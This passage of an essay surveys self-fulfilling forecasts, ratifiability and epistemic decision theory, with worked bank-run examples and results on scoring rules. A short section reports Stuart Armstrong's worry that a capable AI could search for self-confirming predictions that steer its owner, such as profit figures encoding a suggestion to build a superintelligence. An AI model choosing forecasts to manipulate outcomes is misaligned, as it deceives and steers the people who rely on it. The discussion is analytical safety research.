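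An accident of timing can still do great harm to depositors, even if no one steers the outcome. Suppose the newspaper trains its first model on data from a quiet decade and starts by announcing 0.05. Retraining moves the forecast to 0.1. If the newspaper instead trains the same model just after a banking crisis and starts at 0.65, retraining moves the forecast to 0.9, and its forecasts help to prolong the crisis.

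Someone who knew how readers react could also steer the outcome by choosing the first forecast. Any first forecast above 0.6 would eventually lead to 0.9, and every later adjustment would be based only on the data. The people who train the model can therefore still select an outcome, even though retraining removes the model's incentive to select one.

### How bad a self-confirming prediction can be

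To avoid the choice, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using predictors only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. The second condition matters because even a unique self-confirming prediction can be very far from what would have happened without it, as the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Predicting perverse donors*.

He imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks it to predict her gift. She will tear up the cheque and give £1 less than the charity predicts, but never less than £0. The only accurate prediction is £0. If she instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. These answers would be the same whatever the amount on the original cheque, and even if she changed the prediction by a penny instead of a pound.

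Allowing approximate predictions doesn't solve the problem. If the charity accepts any prediction within £1 of the truth, every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 passes. Armstrong adds that one could redesign the example so that only predictions in some arbitrary range would be that accurate.

This extreme result occurs only if the donor follows the prediction pound for pound. Suppose instead that she starts from £1,000,000, moves her gift 50p towards the prediction for each pound of difference, and then subtracts £1. The accurate prediction is then £999,998. If she moves her gift 99p per pound, it is £999,900. A small perversity therefore does little harm unless people follow predictions almost completely.

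Armstrong agrees that real donations are rarely so sensitive. He is more worried about predictions that suggest a new course of action. His example is the owner of a company worth $1 million, with annual profits of $100,000, who asks a capable AI to predict next year's profit. If it predicts zero, the owner assumes disaster is coming and closes the company. If it predicts $10 million, the owner looks for a project that might earn that much, finds a very risky one and puts everything into it. Either prediction might come true because the owner trusted it.

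In another example, the digits of the predicted profit encode a suggestion to build a superintelligence, which then earns exactly that amount. Armstrong notes that an AI could find such a prediction by searching for figures that would prove correct if predicted, even if creating a superintelligence was not its goal.

Whether an AI would do this depends on how well such strange predictions confirm themselves and whether the AI could find them. Armstrong thinks a simple sequence predictor without a good model of the world probably couldn't find them. One reader objected that a naive predictor's past data would contain no examples of manipulation to learn from. Armstrong replied that it might learn gradually, because even ordinary forecasts change people's behaviour a little. This is possible, but it assumes that training rewards a predictor for the effects of its forecasts, which not every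 training method does.

### Choosing what to believe

If several forecasts would be accurate, one could openly choose among them by their consequences. Abram Demski's *FixDT* describes a theory for doing this. The name, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant, is short for "fixed-point decision theory". Demski takes an example from the Harry Potter books, where a traveller can reach a railway platform only by believing that she can walk through the wall. She should therefore believe it if she wants to catch the train.

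An agent who uses FixDT starts with a view of how the world would respond to each set of probabilities she might adopt. This is a reaction function for her beliefs. She then chooses her probabilities under two constraints:

- The epistemic constraint is that they must be a fixed point, so that adopting them does not make them wrong.
- The instrumental constraint is that, among the fixed points, she must choose one with the highest expected utility.

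A newspaper that followed this theory and wanted to protect depositors would announce 0.1. It would be steering, since it would choose the forecast for the outcome it brings about, but the forecast would be accurate and its readers would share the aim.

Demski also uses the theory to explain action. If a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot is confident that it will, the robot can act just by choosing what to believe. Amelia would adopt the belief that she will take b, the best ratifiable option, and then take it. In Newcomb's problem, however, FixDT differs from the rule of taking the best ratifiable option. The belief that she will take one box and probably find money in it can be self-consistent, so FixDT allows it and ranks it above the poorer alternative. Ratifiability requires her act to be the best one given her beliefs, but FixDT's epistemic constraint requires only that those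 beliefs be accurate.

Demski doubts that an agent could learn which fixed points are available. Suppose the newspaper always announces 0.9 and has two theories about how its readers react. One is the true reaction function. Under the other, the probability of a run is always halfway between the forecast and 0.9. Both theories give a probability of 0.9 when the forecast is 0.9, so the newspaper can never learn from its data which is right. If it believes the false theory, it will think that a forecast of 0.1 would make the true probability 0.5, so it will never announce 0.1, even though that forecast would have been accurate and much better for depositors.

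An agent is more likely to learn a fixed point that attracts retraining. When a forecast is near such a point, the true probability is even nearer, so outcomes tend to favour theories that move the forecast towards the point. Near a fixed point that repels retraining, outcomes favour theories that move the forecast away. Demski presents this as a reason for pessimism, not a proof, and stresses that the fixed points an agent can learn may be terrible while the ones it can't learn are wonderful.

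He illustrates the danger with a news network that forecasts the number of bank runs each week. The network insists on accuracy, and if several forecasts would be accurate, it chooses the one with the fewest runs. But the actual number is usually about 5 percent higher than the forecast. If the network always forecasts the previous week's number, its forecasts double in about 14 weeks. A forecast of zero runs would be accurate, but each honest correction moves the forecast further from zero.

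The network's executives consider cutting every forecast by 10 percent. If viewers believed the lower numbers, runs would fall by about 5.5 percent a week. But viewers might notice the cut and correct for it, and runs would then increase as before. Demski also objects that the altered numbers are no longer really probabilities. The network would give up the accuracy that made its forecasts worth consulting.

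Stability gives a predictor the equivalent of FixDT's epistemic constraint, at least if the predictor can report any probability and its scoring rule is strictly proper. Stability doesn't provide an instrumental constraint. Designers can add one, for instance by always publishing the lowest fixed point or by letting auditors check how the system breaks ties, but they then have to defend their choice of outcome. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw her money can rely on a stable forecast of 0.9, but she can't tell from it whether the bank was already failing or would probably have survived if the newspaper had announced 0.1.

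## Objections to ratifiability as a rule of choice

A decision problem can have no ratifiable option, or several. Some philosophers make the stronger objection that the rule excludes good options or requires poor ones. Much of the recent debate began with an attack on causal decision theory that initially made ratifiability seem attractive again.

### The Psychopath Button

Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, describes Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul thinks the world would be much better without psychopaths, but he would rather live among them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it would not make him a psychopath, but it would be strong evidence that he already was one.

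Suppose that pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is, and that not pressing is worth 0. He thinks he has a 91 percent chance of being a psychopath if he presses and a 1 percent chance if he doesn't. He currently thinks he has a 5 percent chance of pressing, so he puts his overall chance of being a psychopath at 5.5 percent. Pressing is then worth 0.945 × 10 − 0.055 × 90 = 4.5, so he should press according to causal decision theory, even though he thinks he has a 91 percent chance of dying if he does.

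Egan thinks this is plainly irrational. He argues that when there are two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, unless the other possible outcome is good enough to justify the gamble. In his second case, Mary, a good shot, is deciding whether to kill Alfred. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. Most people who shoot do so because of a brain lesion that also spoils their aim at the critical moment, so they miss. Mary currently thinks she would hit, so under causal decision theory she should shoot. Egan reports that some people have no clear intuition about Mary, but that almost everyone thinks Paul shouldn't press.

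He blames the way causal decision theory holds an agent's present beliefs fixed while she compares her options. If an infallible prophecy says that a rabid dog will bite her, she should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. Poisoning the neighbours' dogs would waste time, because she already knows it will fail.

Ratifiability looked like a good remedy because the test evaluates pressing by the beliefs Paul would have after deciding to press:

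| Supposed decision | Chance that Paul is a psychopath | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing | Ratifiable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press | 0.91 | −81 | 0 | No |
| Don't press | 0.01 | 9 | 0 | No |

Ratifiability correctly rules out pressing, but it also rules out not pressing, because if Paul decides to leave the button alone, he has good evidence that he could press it safely. Neuteboom, in *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?*, explains that Egan therefore considered a "lexical" version of ratificationism, which still recommends something when no option is ratifiable. One natural fallback is to compare the options as evidential decision theory does. Pressing is then worth −81 and not pressing 0, so Paul leaves the button alone.

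### Joyce's reply

The philosopher James Joyce replied in 2012 that causal decision theory doesn't need this extra test. He argued that an agent should act on her estimates of what her options would cause only when those estimates reflect all the relevant evidence she can get without giving anything up. Paul has ignored one such piece of evidence, his own inclination to press.

Let x be Paul's credence that he will press. His chance of being a psychopath is then 0.01 + 0.9x, and pressing is worth 9 − 90x. At x = 0.05 this is 4.5, so he leans towards pressing. But as x rises, the value of pressing falls, and it reaches 0 at x = 0.1. Paul then has no reason to lean further either way. According to Joyce, Paul should decide using the beliefs he has at this point, and on those beliefs pressing is no better than not pressing.

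A ratificationist who allows mixtures reaches the same result, because pressing with probability 0.1 is ratifiable. Joyce reaches it by applying an ordinary requirement to use one's evidence, which seems easier to defend than a special test for decisions.

Even on this reply, causal decision theory permits Paul either to press or not to press at x = 0.1. If he presses, he will at once think it 91 percent likely that he has killed himself. Joyce can answer that Paul gets this evidence only when he decides, so he couldn't have used it earlier. That answer is coherent, but it won't satisfy anyone who shares Egan's view that pressing is obviously wrong.

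Other philosophers deny that the case adds anything new. Williamson (2021), in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, argues that the button is no counterexample to causal decision theory, given what causal decision theorists already accept about Newcomb's problem. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, agrees, though he is an evidentialist, that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute causal decision theory, neither do Egan's cases. He later argued that nobody can both condemn pressing and endorse taking two boxes unless rational preferences can be intransitive, meaning that someone could rationally prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

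Paul's case is still more troubling than the earlier version of Newcomb's problem, in which someone who had decided to take both boxes still thought this was better than taking one, by 5. If Paul has decided to press, he thinks pressing is worse than not pressing, by 81. A causal decision theorist can endorse taking both boxes without endorsing an act that the agent will think harmful as soon as she chooses it.

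Joyce's advice to update first does remove some embarrassing verdicts. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow describes a choice between three doors. Door P has $100 behind it. Opening door X costs $100. A predictor who is always right left $101 behind door Q if he foresaw X, and otherwise left nothing there. If the agent is more than 99.1 percent sure that she will open X, Q has a slightly higher expected value than P, so under causal decision theory she should open Q, where she will find nothing. But once she leans towards Q, her confidence in X falls and P looks best. P is also the only ratifiable option, so here the ratifiability test and the updating lead to the same sensible choice.

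### When the only ratifiable option is poor

In other problems, the only ratifiable option is a bad one. Suppose an agent can choose A, B or C, and a predictor who is always right has already foreseen her choice. These are the payoffs:

| | Predictor foresaw A | Predictor foresaw B | Predictor foresaw C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose A | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Choose B | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Choose C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

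If she has decided on A, she expects 9 from A and 10 from B, so A is not ratifiable. B is not ratifiable for the same reason. If she has decided on C, she expects 1 from C and nothing from A or B, so C is ratifiable. Under a rule that requires a ratifiable option whenever there is one, she must choose C and get 1, when she could have had 9 from A.

In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz credits this objection to a 1984 book by Skyrms. Schwarz's own example adds a third option to his black and white boxes, which is to open neither and receive one cent. If the predictor foresaw this choice, both boxes are empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable option, even though an agent who opens either box can be almost certain of getting at least a dollar.

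Anil Gupta used a similar problem, which Egan discusses, against the lexical version of ratificationism. Someone must choose between smoking cigars, smoking cigarettes and not smoking. Because of how various brain lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would usually have done better with cigarettes, and cigarette smokers with cigars. Both groups would have done worse by not smoking. Nonsmokers are usually better off as they are. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable option, and the lexical rule requires it, because the rule's fallback applies only when no option is ratifiable. Neuteboom follows Gupta in rejecting the rule.

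The objection is stronger in a game from Skyrms, similar to examples by Rabinowicz, where the only ratifiable option is weakly dominated by both alternatives. Each alternative does at least as well whatever the other player does, and better in some cases.

The usual remedy is to let the agent choose a mixture of options. Suppose the predictor knows the probability with which she chooses each option but not the outcome, and predicts each option with that same probability. If she mixes A and B evenly, each is worth 9.5 to her and C is worth nothing. The even mixture is therefore ratifiable, and it is worth more to her than choosing A or B outright.

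C is still ratifiable, as is a mixture that chooses C about 90 percent of the time and divides the rest equally between A and B. That mixture is worth only about 0.9, even less than C. But V-ratificationism, Spencer's name for the rule that selects the best ratifiable option, now selects the even mixture. Schwarz repairs his own example in the same way, by counting a state of indecision between the two boxes as an option. He points out that this state is better than taking the cent, whether judged by the beliefs that go with each option or by any sensible beliefs the agent might start with.

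As in Death in Damascus, the remedy fails if the predictor can foresee how the coin will land, because the mixture then always pays 9 while choosing A outright still looks worth 9.5. It also fails if randomising has a cost. Skyrms notes that randomising might be expensive enough to make an ordinary option preferable, but in this problem any cost is enough. If the agent has to pay 0.01 for the coin, the even mixture is worth 9.49, while A is worth 9.5 because she can choose it without paying. C is again the only ratifiable option, so the agent gives up 8.49 because the mixture is worth 0.01 less than A.

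### Degrees of ratifiability

An obvious response is to let ratifiability come in degrees. *Graded Ratifiability* (Barnett 2022) argues that it should, since one unratifiable option may still be preferable to another. A simple measure of an option's shortfall is how much better the best alternative looks to an agent who supposes she has chosen that option. Pressing the button falls short by 81 and not pressing by 9, so Paul should not press. The graded rule gives this correct verdict without using mixtures or comparing the two acts' evidential values.

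This measure does not solve the three-option problem. A and B each fall short by 1, while C is better than its alternatives by 1, so C still ranks first. Comparing two options at a time, as with Amelia's envelopes, gives a better result. If the agent has decided on A, A is better than C by 9. If she has decided on C, C is better than A by 1. A has the larger margin, so A beats C, and B also beats C.

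Podgorski built a general theory out of contests between pairs of options in *Tournament Decision Theory* (2022). Such theories need a further rule for choosing a winner, because the contests can form a cycle in which each option loses to another. Most of the difficulty of grading comes from problems with more than two options, which are also the problems where the original test goes most badly wrong.

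Egan argued that no kind of ratificationism could avoid his problems, which include the Psychopath Button, Gupta's problem and the Smoking Lesion. In the Smoking Lesion, Susan would like to smoke and knows that smoking is linked to cancer only because a lesion tends to cause both. Most people think she should smoke. Johan Gustafsson defended ratificationism by developing a new version that gives the intuitively right answer in all three cases. If smoking is the right answer in Gupta's problem, the new version must allow an option that fails Jeffrey's original test even though another option passes it. Gustafsson's defence therefore supports the idea that agents should consider the evidence their choices provide, but not Jeffrey's test.

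In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow (2020) tries to say which evidence should count. An act can be good news about how the world already is or about how the act itself would improve it. Gallow thinks that only the second is a reason to act. Taking one box is good news about what is in the opaque box, but not about what taking one box would achieve. Pressing the button is bad news about what pressing would achieve, so Paul should take it seriously.

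A theory of this kind can give advice that doesn't change as the agent changes her mind about what she will do. Gallow calls such theories "stable", in a sense unrelated to retraining. He finds unstable theories unnatural, because their permission to choose an option may disappear as soon as the agent acts on it.

But *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* proves that, given a few mild assumptions, no theory with steady advice can satisfy the Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when an agent's choice can't influence whether some event happens, and two options are equally rational on the supposition that it doesn't happen. It says that she should then compare the options on the supposition that it does.

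Death in Damascus can illustrate the conflict. Suppose Death sometimes takes a day off, and on those days the man survives wherever he is. If the man stays in Damascus, there is a 50% chance that Death is off and a 50% chance that Death is waiting there. If he goes to Aleppo, Death is certainly waiting there. His choice is evidence about Death's schedule but doesn't affect it.

On days off, the two cities are equally good. On working days, Death is always in the city the man chooses, so neither city has an advantage. By the Sure Thing Principle, the man should therefore be indifferent. But the graded rule prefers Damascus. If he has decided to stay, going to Aleppo would be better by 5 on average, and if he has decided to go, staying would be better by 10. Damascus has the smaller shortfall only because staying suggests that Death may be off duty. A causal decision theorist can fairly object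 that the man is choosing Damascus because it is good news about Death's schedule, which his choice does not affect.

Gallow favours theories with steady advice and concludes that their supporters must give up the principle. The proof is equally consistent with giving up steady advice instead. Either way, it makes graded ratifiability harder to present as a small correction to causal decision theory.

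### Why give up a better result?

Evidentialists such as Ahmed can object more simply that choosing the ratifiable option leaves the agent with less. In the three-option problem without mixtures, people who choose A get 9 and people who choose C get 1, and everyone knows this in advance. They can argue that an agent has no good reason to give up 8 so that she won't wish, after choosing, that she had chosen differently.

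Causal decision theorists usually answer that an agent who chooses A is ignoring something she knows. Schwarz imagines an adviser who has looked inside the black and white boxes. An evidentialist chooses the black box and its $2. She already knows that the adviser would tell her to open the white box, and that her choice can't change what is inside. To Schwarz, opening the black box looks just as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

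This is a good argument against being satisfied with A, but it doesn't support C. An adviser who knew that the predictor had foreseen A would recommend B, and one who knew that it had foreseen B would recommend A. Neither would recommend C, which would pay nothing. Only an agent who has already settled on C has a reason of this kind to choose it. So the evidentialist objection seems right about the three-option problem, even for someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

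A problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells is a similar challenge to ordinary causal decision theory. An agent can take an envelope that holds $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. A predictor called the Frustrater has already filled the boxes. If he predicted that she would take the first box, he put all $100 in the second, and if he predicted that she would take the second, he put it all in the first. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. He is nearly always right, so people who take a box usually get nothing. An evidentialist therefore takes the envelope.

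A causal decision theorist never takes the envelope, because however she divides her credence, the expected contents of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more to her. No option is ratifiable, but someone who has decided on the envelope thinks a box would be better by only $10, while someone who has decided on a box thinks the other box would be better by nearly $100. The graded rule therefore picks the envelope, as evidential decision theory does.

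Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that taking the envelope may simply reflect risk aversion. Many people would prefer the envelope's certain $40 to a box with an even chance of holding $100 or nothing. Causal decision theorists can either accept a version of their theory that allows for risk aversion or explain the intuition away as they do in other cases. Solomon suggests that the same reply might help with the Psychopath Button. Risk aversion may account for some people's intuitions, but an agent who doesn't mind risk at all could still prefer the envelope because people who take it usually get more.

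The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends causal decision theory against several of Ahmed's other objections, arguing that they assume a disputed principle about sequences of choices. A common view is that a sequence is rational if each choice in it is rational, so an agent shouldn't be criticised merely because another sequence would have turned out better. The encyclopedia also reports that Bacon showed in 2022 that only causal decision theory maximizes the expectation of an option's actual value, and that Nielsen showed in 2024 that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. These results may help to explain why an agent should ignore the news her act brings, but they don't show that she should also insist on a ratifiable option.

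Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that neither causal nor evidential decision theory gets every case right. In his view, Newcomb's problem supports the causal theory, while some of Ahmed's examples support the evidential theory. He proposes judging an option by how probable a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent takes that option and everything her decision doesn't affect is as it actually is.

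### A forecast that creeps towards a bank run

A predictor can also have a single stable prediction that is much worse than one that narrowly fails. Suppose that readers always suspect a newspaper's forecast of a bank run of being slightly too low, and that the true probability of a run is

f(p) = min(1, p + 0.01).

If the newspaper announces 0, the true probability is 0.01, so the forecast is only slightly wrong. The only fixed point is 1, where a run is certain. If the newspaper refits its model after each announcement, it announces 0.01, then 0.02, and reaches 1 after 100 refits. Each refit corrects an error of only 0.01 and appears to reduce the Brier loss by 0.0001.

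Joyce's reply doesn't help here. Paul can safely keep updating his beliefs because thinking about the button doesn't make him a psychopath. But when the newspaper publishes an updated forecast, a run becomes more likely, so the forecast needs correcting again. The newspaper could avoid the 100 refits by working out the whole reaction function in private, but 1 would still be the only exactly right forecast.

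The evidentialist's advice to compare results helps only if the newspaper judges them by the right measure. If it considers only its score, announcing 1 has a Brier loss of 0 and announcing 0 has a loss of 0.01, so forecasting a certain run is also performatively optimal. If it considers what happens to depositors, announcing 0 is clearly better. A causal decision theorist who knew f would agree in both cases, because the forecast influences whether a run happens.

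Mixtures partly avoid this problem. Suppose the newspaper tosses a fair coin between announcing 0 and announcing 0.02. The true probabilities are then 0.01 and 0.03, and the average loss is 0.0196. The best single forecast for the combined outcomes, 0.02, has the same loss, so the mixture is stable in Farina and Perdomo's sense. The average chance of a run is only 2 percent. But each announcement is wrong, as with the bridge forecasts. Tossing a coin between 0.90 and 0.92 would also be stable in this sense, so a designer would need another reason to prefer the lower pair.

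Barnett's idea of degrees of ratifiability is the most useful of these replies to a designer, provided she uses it to set a tolerance and not to rank forecasts. If she minimises the error, she gets a forecast of 1, which has no error. If she accepts errors of up to 0.01, the newspaper can announce 0 and print the margin of error beside it. The forecast is almost as accurate, and depositors avoid the run that a forecast of 1 would make certain.

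The tolerance doesn't rule out forecasts other than 0, though. Every forecast from 0 to 1 is within 0.01 of the truth once the newspaper has announced it, much as every gift was within £1 of the prediction in Armstrong's perverse donor example. She still needs a rule for choosing a forecast, such as publishing the lowest, just as she would if there were several fixed points.

Like the donor's extreme gifts, the certain run depends on people following the forecast point for point, so the designer should check how closely they do. If the true probability were 0.01 + 0.9p, the only fixed point would be 0.1. If it were 0.01 + 0.5p, the only fixed point would be 0.02, and the designer could insist on an exactly self-consistent forecast with little harm to depositors. Measuring this reaction may be hard because newspapers observe too few bank runs. Estimating a frequency near 0.5 to within 0.01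 with 95 percent confidence takes almost 10,000 independent observations.

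## Self-consistency and accuracy as rival aims for a predictor

The newspaper that announces 0 to spare depositors a bank run gives up a little accuracy. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy can face a conflict too, because a belief that is still correct once she holds it is not always the one that ends up closest to the truth.

Philosophers study this choice in epistemic decision theory, which treats degrees of belief, or credences, as options and accuracy as their payoff. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains, the field adapts arguments from ordinary decision theory to defend rules about what to believe, such as the rule that credences should obey the laws of probability. The early arguments assumed that a person's credences don't affect the facts they are about. Hilary Greaves dropped this assumption in her 2013 paper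 and found cases in which pursuing accuracy seems to recommend irrational beliefs.

### Bob's leap and Emily's garden

In one of Greaves's cases, Bob is about to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps him, so if his credence that he will clear it is x, his chance of clearing it is also x. Every credence is therefore a fixed point. But his expected Brier loss is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at x = 0.5 and zero at both x = 0 and x = 1. Bob can be perfectly accurate by being certain either that he will make it or that he will fall, and accuracy gives him no reason to prefer the first.

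In another case, Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − 0.5x. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, so her best credence for each is 0.5. Her total Brier loss across all eleven children is then 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she can somehow convince herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain that they will. Her total loss is then only 1, all of it from her false belief about the child in front of her.

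Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. Under the Brier loss, taking it improves Emily's overall accuracy only if there are more than four children in the summerhouse, but Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, note that one can build a version that improves accuracy under any measure. Only Emily's honest credences are a fixed point. If she takes the bribe, she has a credence of 0 in something plainly true.

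Greaves compared several versions of epistemic decision theory:

- On the evidential version, Emily judges a set of credences by how accurate it would probably be, given that she adopts it.
- On the causal version, she judges it by how accurate her adopting it would cause it to be.
- The deliberational version is also causal, but she must keep updating on the credences she is inclined to adopt, as Joyce advised Paul to do before pressing the button. She may settle only on credences that still look best at the end.

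Under all three versions, Bob should be certain one way or the other, and Emily should take the bribe. Bob and Emily already know exactly how their beliefs affect the facts, so they learn nothing from further deliberation. Greaves concluded that a variant of the causal version handles most puzzles well, but that no version gives the intuitive answer in cases like Emily's.

The versions disagree when a belief is only evidence about the facts. Suppose confidence doesn't help Bob, but a reliable predictor foresaw his credence x and dug the chasm just wide enough to give him a chance x of success. The evidential version still recommends certainty. On the causal version, Bob's beliefs can't change the chasm, so if he currently puts his chance at 0.3, he should adopt a credence of 0.3. The deliberational version permits any credence he would still endorse after settling on it, which here means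 every credence, because all of them are fixed points.

### Two defences of believing one's eyes

Joyce replied to Greaves in a 2018 chapter by applying a ratifiability test to beliefs. A set of credences passes only if, supposing one will adopt it, no other set has higher expected accuracy. Emily's bribed credences fail because, if she supposes she will adopt them, she expects all eleven children to be outside, and being certain of all eleven would have a loss of 0 instead of 1. Her honest credences pass, and so does every credence Bob could have. Joyce's test holds the facts fixed while comparing beliefs, just as the test for performative stability holds the data fixed.

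Joyce justifies the test on the grounds that credences are meant to be used in making estimates and decisions rather than chosen. If Emily took the bribe and then had to throw a ball across the lawn, she would still want to aim it away from the child. Her credence of 0 would not guide what she did, so Joyce regards it as a sham.

The test seems too strict for people, though, because they are often unsure what their own credences are. Someone might bet as if her credence in rain were 1/3 without being certain that it is. Supposing she is in this state, she could be more accurate by being certain of her own credence and keeping everything else the same. Her state therefore fails the test, although it is genuine. This objection matters less for a newspaper, since it is scored on its forecasts of bank runs and not on its opinions about those forecasts.

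Konek and Levinstein defend honest belief in a different way. They start from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a detective who follows a man around a shop and records what he buys. If the man has butter on his shopping list but puts margarine in his basket, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective then writes "butter", her record is wrong. Actions are good when they make the world fit one's desires, but beliefs are good when they fit the world.

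Konek and Levinstein therefore separate the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it. Emily should judge the act by its effects, and if she wants only accuracy, her best act is to take the bribe. She should judge the state by how well it fits the world as it is, and her bribed credences fit it worse than certainty about all eleven children would. She can't get that better fit by changing her mind, because if she became certain about all eleven, each of the ten would have only an even chance of coming out, and her expected loss would be 5. Konek and Levinstein think that rationality concerns the state, so on their view Emily is irrational if she takes the bribe, even though it was her best act.

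The philosopher Richard Pettigrew rejects this reply and thinks the intuition against taking the bribe is mistaken. The distinction between judging a state and judging an act is useful for thinking about predictors whoever is right about Emily. Konek and Levinstein judge a state by holding the world fixed and comparing credences, which picks out fixed points when the agent can have any credence she likes. When they judge an act, they count its effects, as performative optimality does. A company that wants the lowest loss and a reader who wants a correct forecast can therefore evaluate the same forecast differently without either being mistaken.

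### Whether belief aims at the truth

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, thinks that defending honest belief has a drawback. Her main example resembles Bob's leap. A yoga teacher who is always right tells a student that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her credence that she can do it. If the student's credence was already 0.5, an ordinary update on this news leaves it there. A policy of aiming at the truth would require a credence of 0 or 1, since only those guarantee perfect accuracy.

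Carr gives three reasons to think the evidence permits a credence of 0.5. The student might have good evidence, perhaps from brain scans, that she is the kind of person who stays unsure in such situations. The teacher's news also favours success no more than failure, so an even credence seems at least reasonable. And it would be odd if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure, but nothing in between.

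Carr concludes that rational belief follows the evidence and does not aim at accuracy. But many philosophers have justified rules about evidence by showing that following them maximizes expected accuracy. She points out that the "expected accuracy" in their proofs ignores the effect of adopting the credence. This makes the proofs work, but it also means they don't show that following the rules brings anyone closer to the truth. In her view, philosophers still need to explain why anyone should maximize this quantity.

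A variant of Carr's example shows that counting a credence's effects on the outcome can give strange results. Suppose the student will succeed if and only if her credence in success is at most 0.5. The bridge that jams unless the traffic service announces a chance of a jam above 1/2 has the same structure. The student's most accurate credences are 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, which don't add up to 1. Likewise, a traffic service with a separate Brier loss for each number would do best by announcing a 50 percent chance of a jam and no chance of a clear road. The philosopher Michael Caie argued that such credences can be rational. Carr thinks they show instead that rationality isn't a matter of producing accurate beliefs, though she admits that no option here is attractive.

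Carr also objects to using fixed points as the standard. In one hypothetical case, any credence the student adopts will make her chance of success 0.5 higher or lower than that credence, except 0.79, which will make the chance exactly 0.79. Carr says this is no reason to think the evidence supports 0.79. That seems right about the student's private opinion. But if the teacher had to publish a forecast that the student would believe, 0.79 would be the only one readers could rely on. Self-consistency can be a sensible requirement for published forecasts even if it doesn't make a belief rational.

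### How far the best-scoring report strays

How much self-consistency a predictor gives up by aiming for the best score depends on how often the two aims conflict and by how much. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that they nearly always conflict. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth and varied range of possibilities, then with probability 1, no report that gives every outcome a positive probability is both a fixed point and performatively optimal. This holds for every strictly proper scoring rule that is smooth enough.

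For a yes-or-no event and the Brier loss, a short calculation shows why. Announcing p has an expected loss of p² − 2p f(p) + f(p). Wherever this is lowest, other than at p = 0 or p = 1, its slope is zero, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The left side is the forecast's error. At a fixed point it is zero, so the right side must also be zero. That happens only if the reaction function is flat there or the fixed point is exactly ½. Greaves has a case of the second kind, in which Alice's boss dislikes confidence and promotes her with probability 1 − x if her credence in promotion is x. The only fixed point is 0.5, which also has the lowest loss, but a slightly different boss would break the tie between the two aims.

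The formula also gives the direction of the error. The best-scoring forecast is further from ½ than the true probability when f slopes upward, as in a bank run, and closer to ½ when f slopes downward, as in a drought. For instance, if f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast is 0.4, but announcing 0.425 gives the lowest loss and makes the true probability about 0.39.

Since p is never more than ½ away from ½, the error is at most half the steepest slope of f. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version for any number of outcomes, using the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier loss. The error of the best-scoring report is at most the steepest slope multiplied by the report's distance from the uniform forecast, which gives every outcome the same probability. When they computed the best reports for straight-line reaction functions with two outcomes, the largest errors reached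 this limit for slopes up to 0.5. A slope of 0.1 allows an error of up to 0.05 in the announced probability, and a slope of 0.5 allows up to 0.25. For steeper slopes the largest error falls, because the true probability follows the forecast so closely that the two can differ only slightly.

They also ran a simulation with five outcomes. They drew 1,000 random reaction functions and searched for the report with the best quadratic score under each, but stopped 52 searches after 120 seconds. In the other 948, the mean inaccuracy was 0.100 and the mean distance from the fixed point was 0.152. Both are straight-line distances across all five probabilities, so an inaccuracy of 0.100 is roughly the error from wrongly moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the reports had an inaccuracy below 0.042, and a quarter had one above 0.138.

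These figures show what can happen when forecasts strongly influence outcomes, but they don't estimate how large real forecasters' errors would be. For each reaction function, Oesterheld and colleagues took each of the five outcomes and randomly drew the probabilities that would follow if the forecaster declared that outcome certain. Changing which outcome is declared certain can therefore change the probabilities drastically. Their regression results imply that the steepest slope of these functions averaged about 0.56, which is probably far higher than for most weather or sales forecasts.

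### Scoring rules that almost close the gap

A designer might try to remove the conflict by changing the scoring rule. For a yes-or-no event and any smooth strictly proper rule, the error of the best report (again, unless it is 0 or 1) is

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p).

Here g(p) measures how fast the expected score of a correct forecast rises with p, so it represents the reward for pushing the probability up. As before, g′(p) measures how heavily the rule penalises small errors near p. The error is small if the penalty is always large compared with the reward. The exponential function g(p) = e^(Kp) has this property when K is large, because g/g′ is 1/K everywhere, and a designer can make K as large as she likes.

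When f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the honest forecast is 0.6, but the newspaper's best report under the Brier loss is 1. Under the exponential rule with K = 50, its best report is 0.62, which makes the true probability 0.61. The exponential rule therefore removes almost all of the error and most of the harm.

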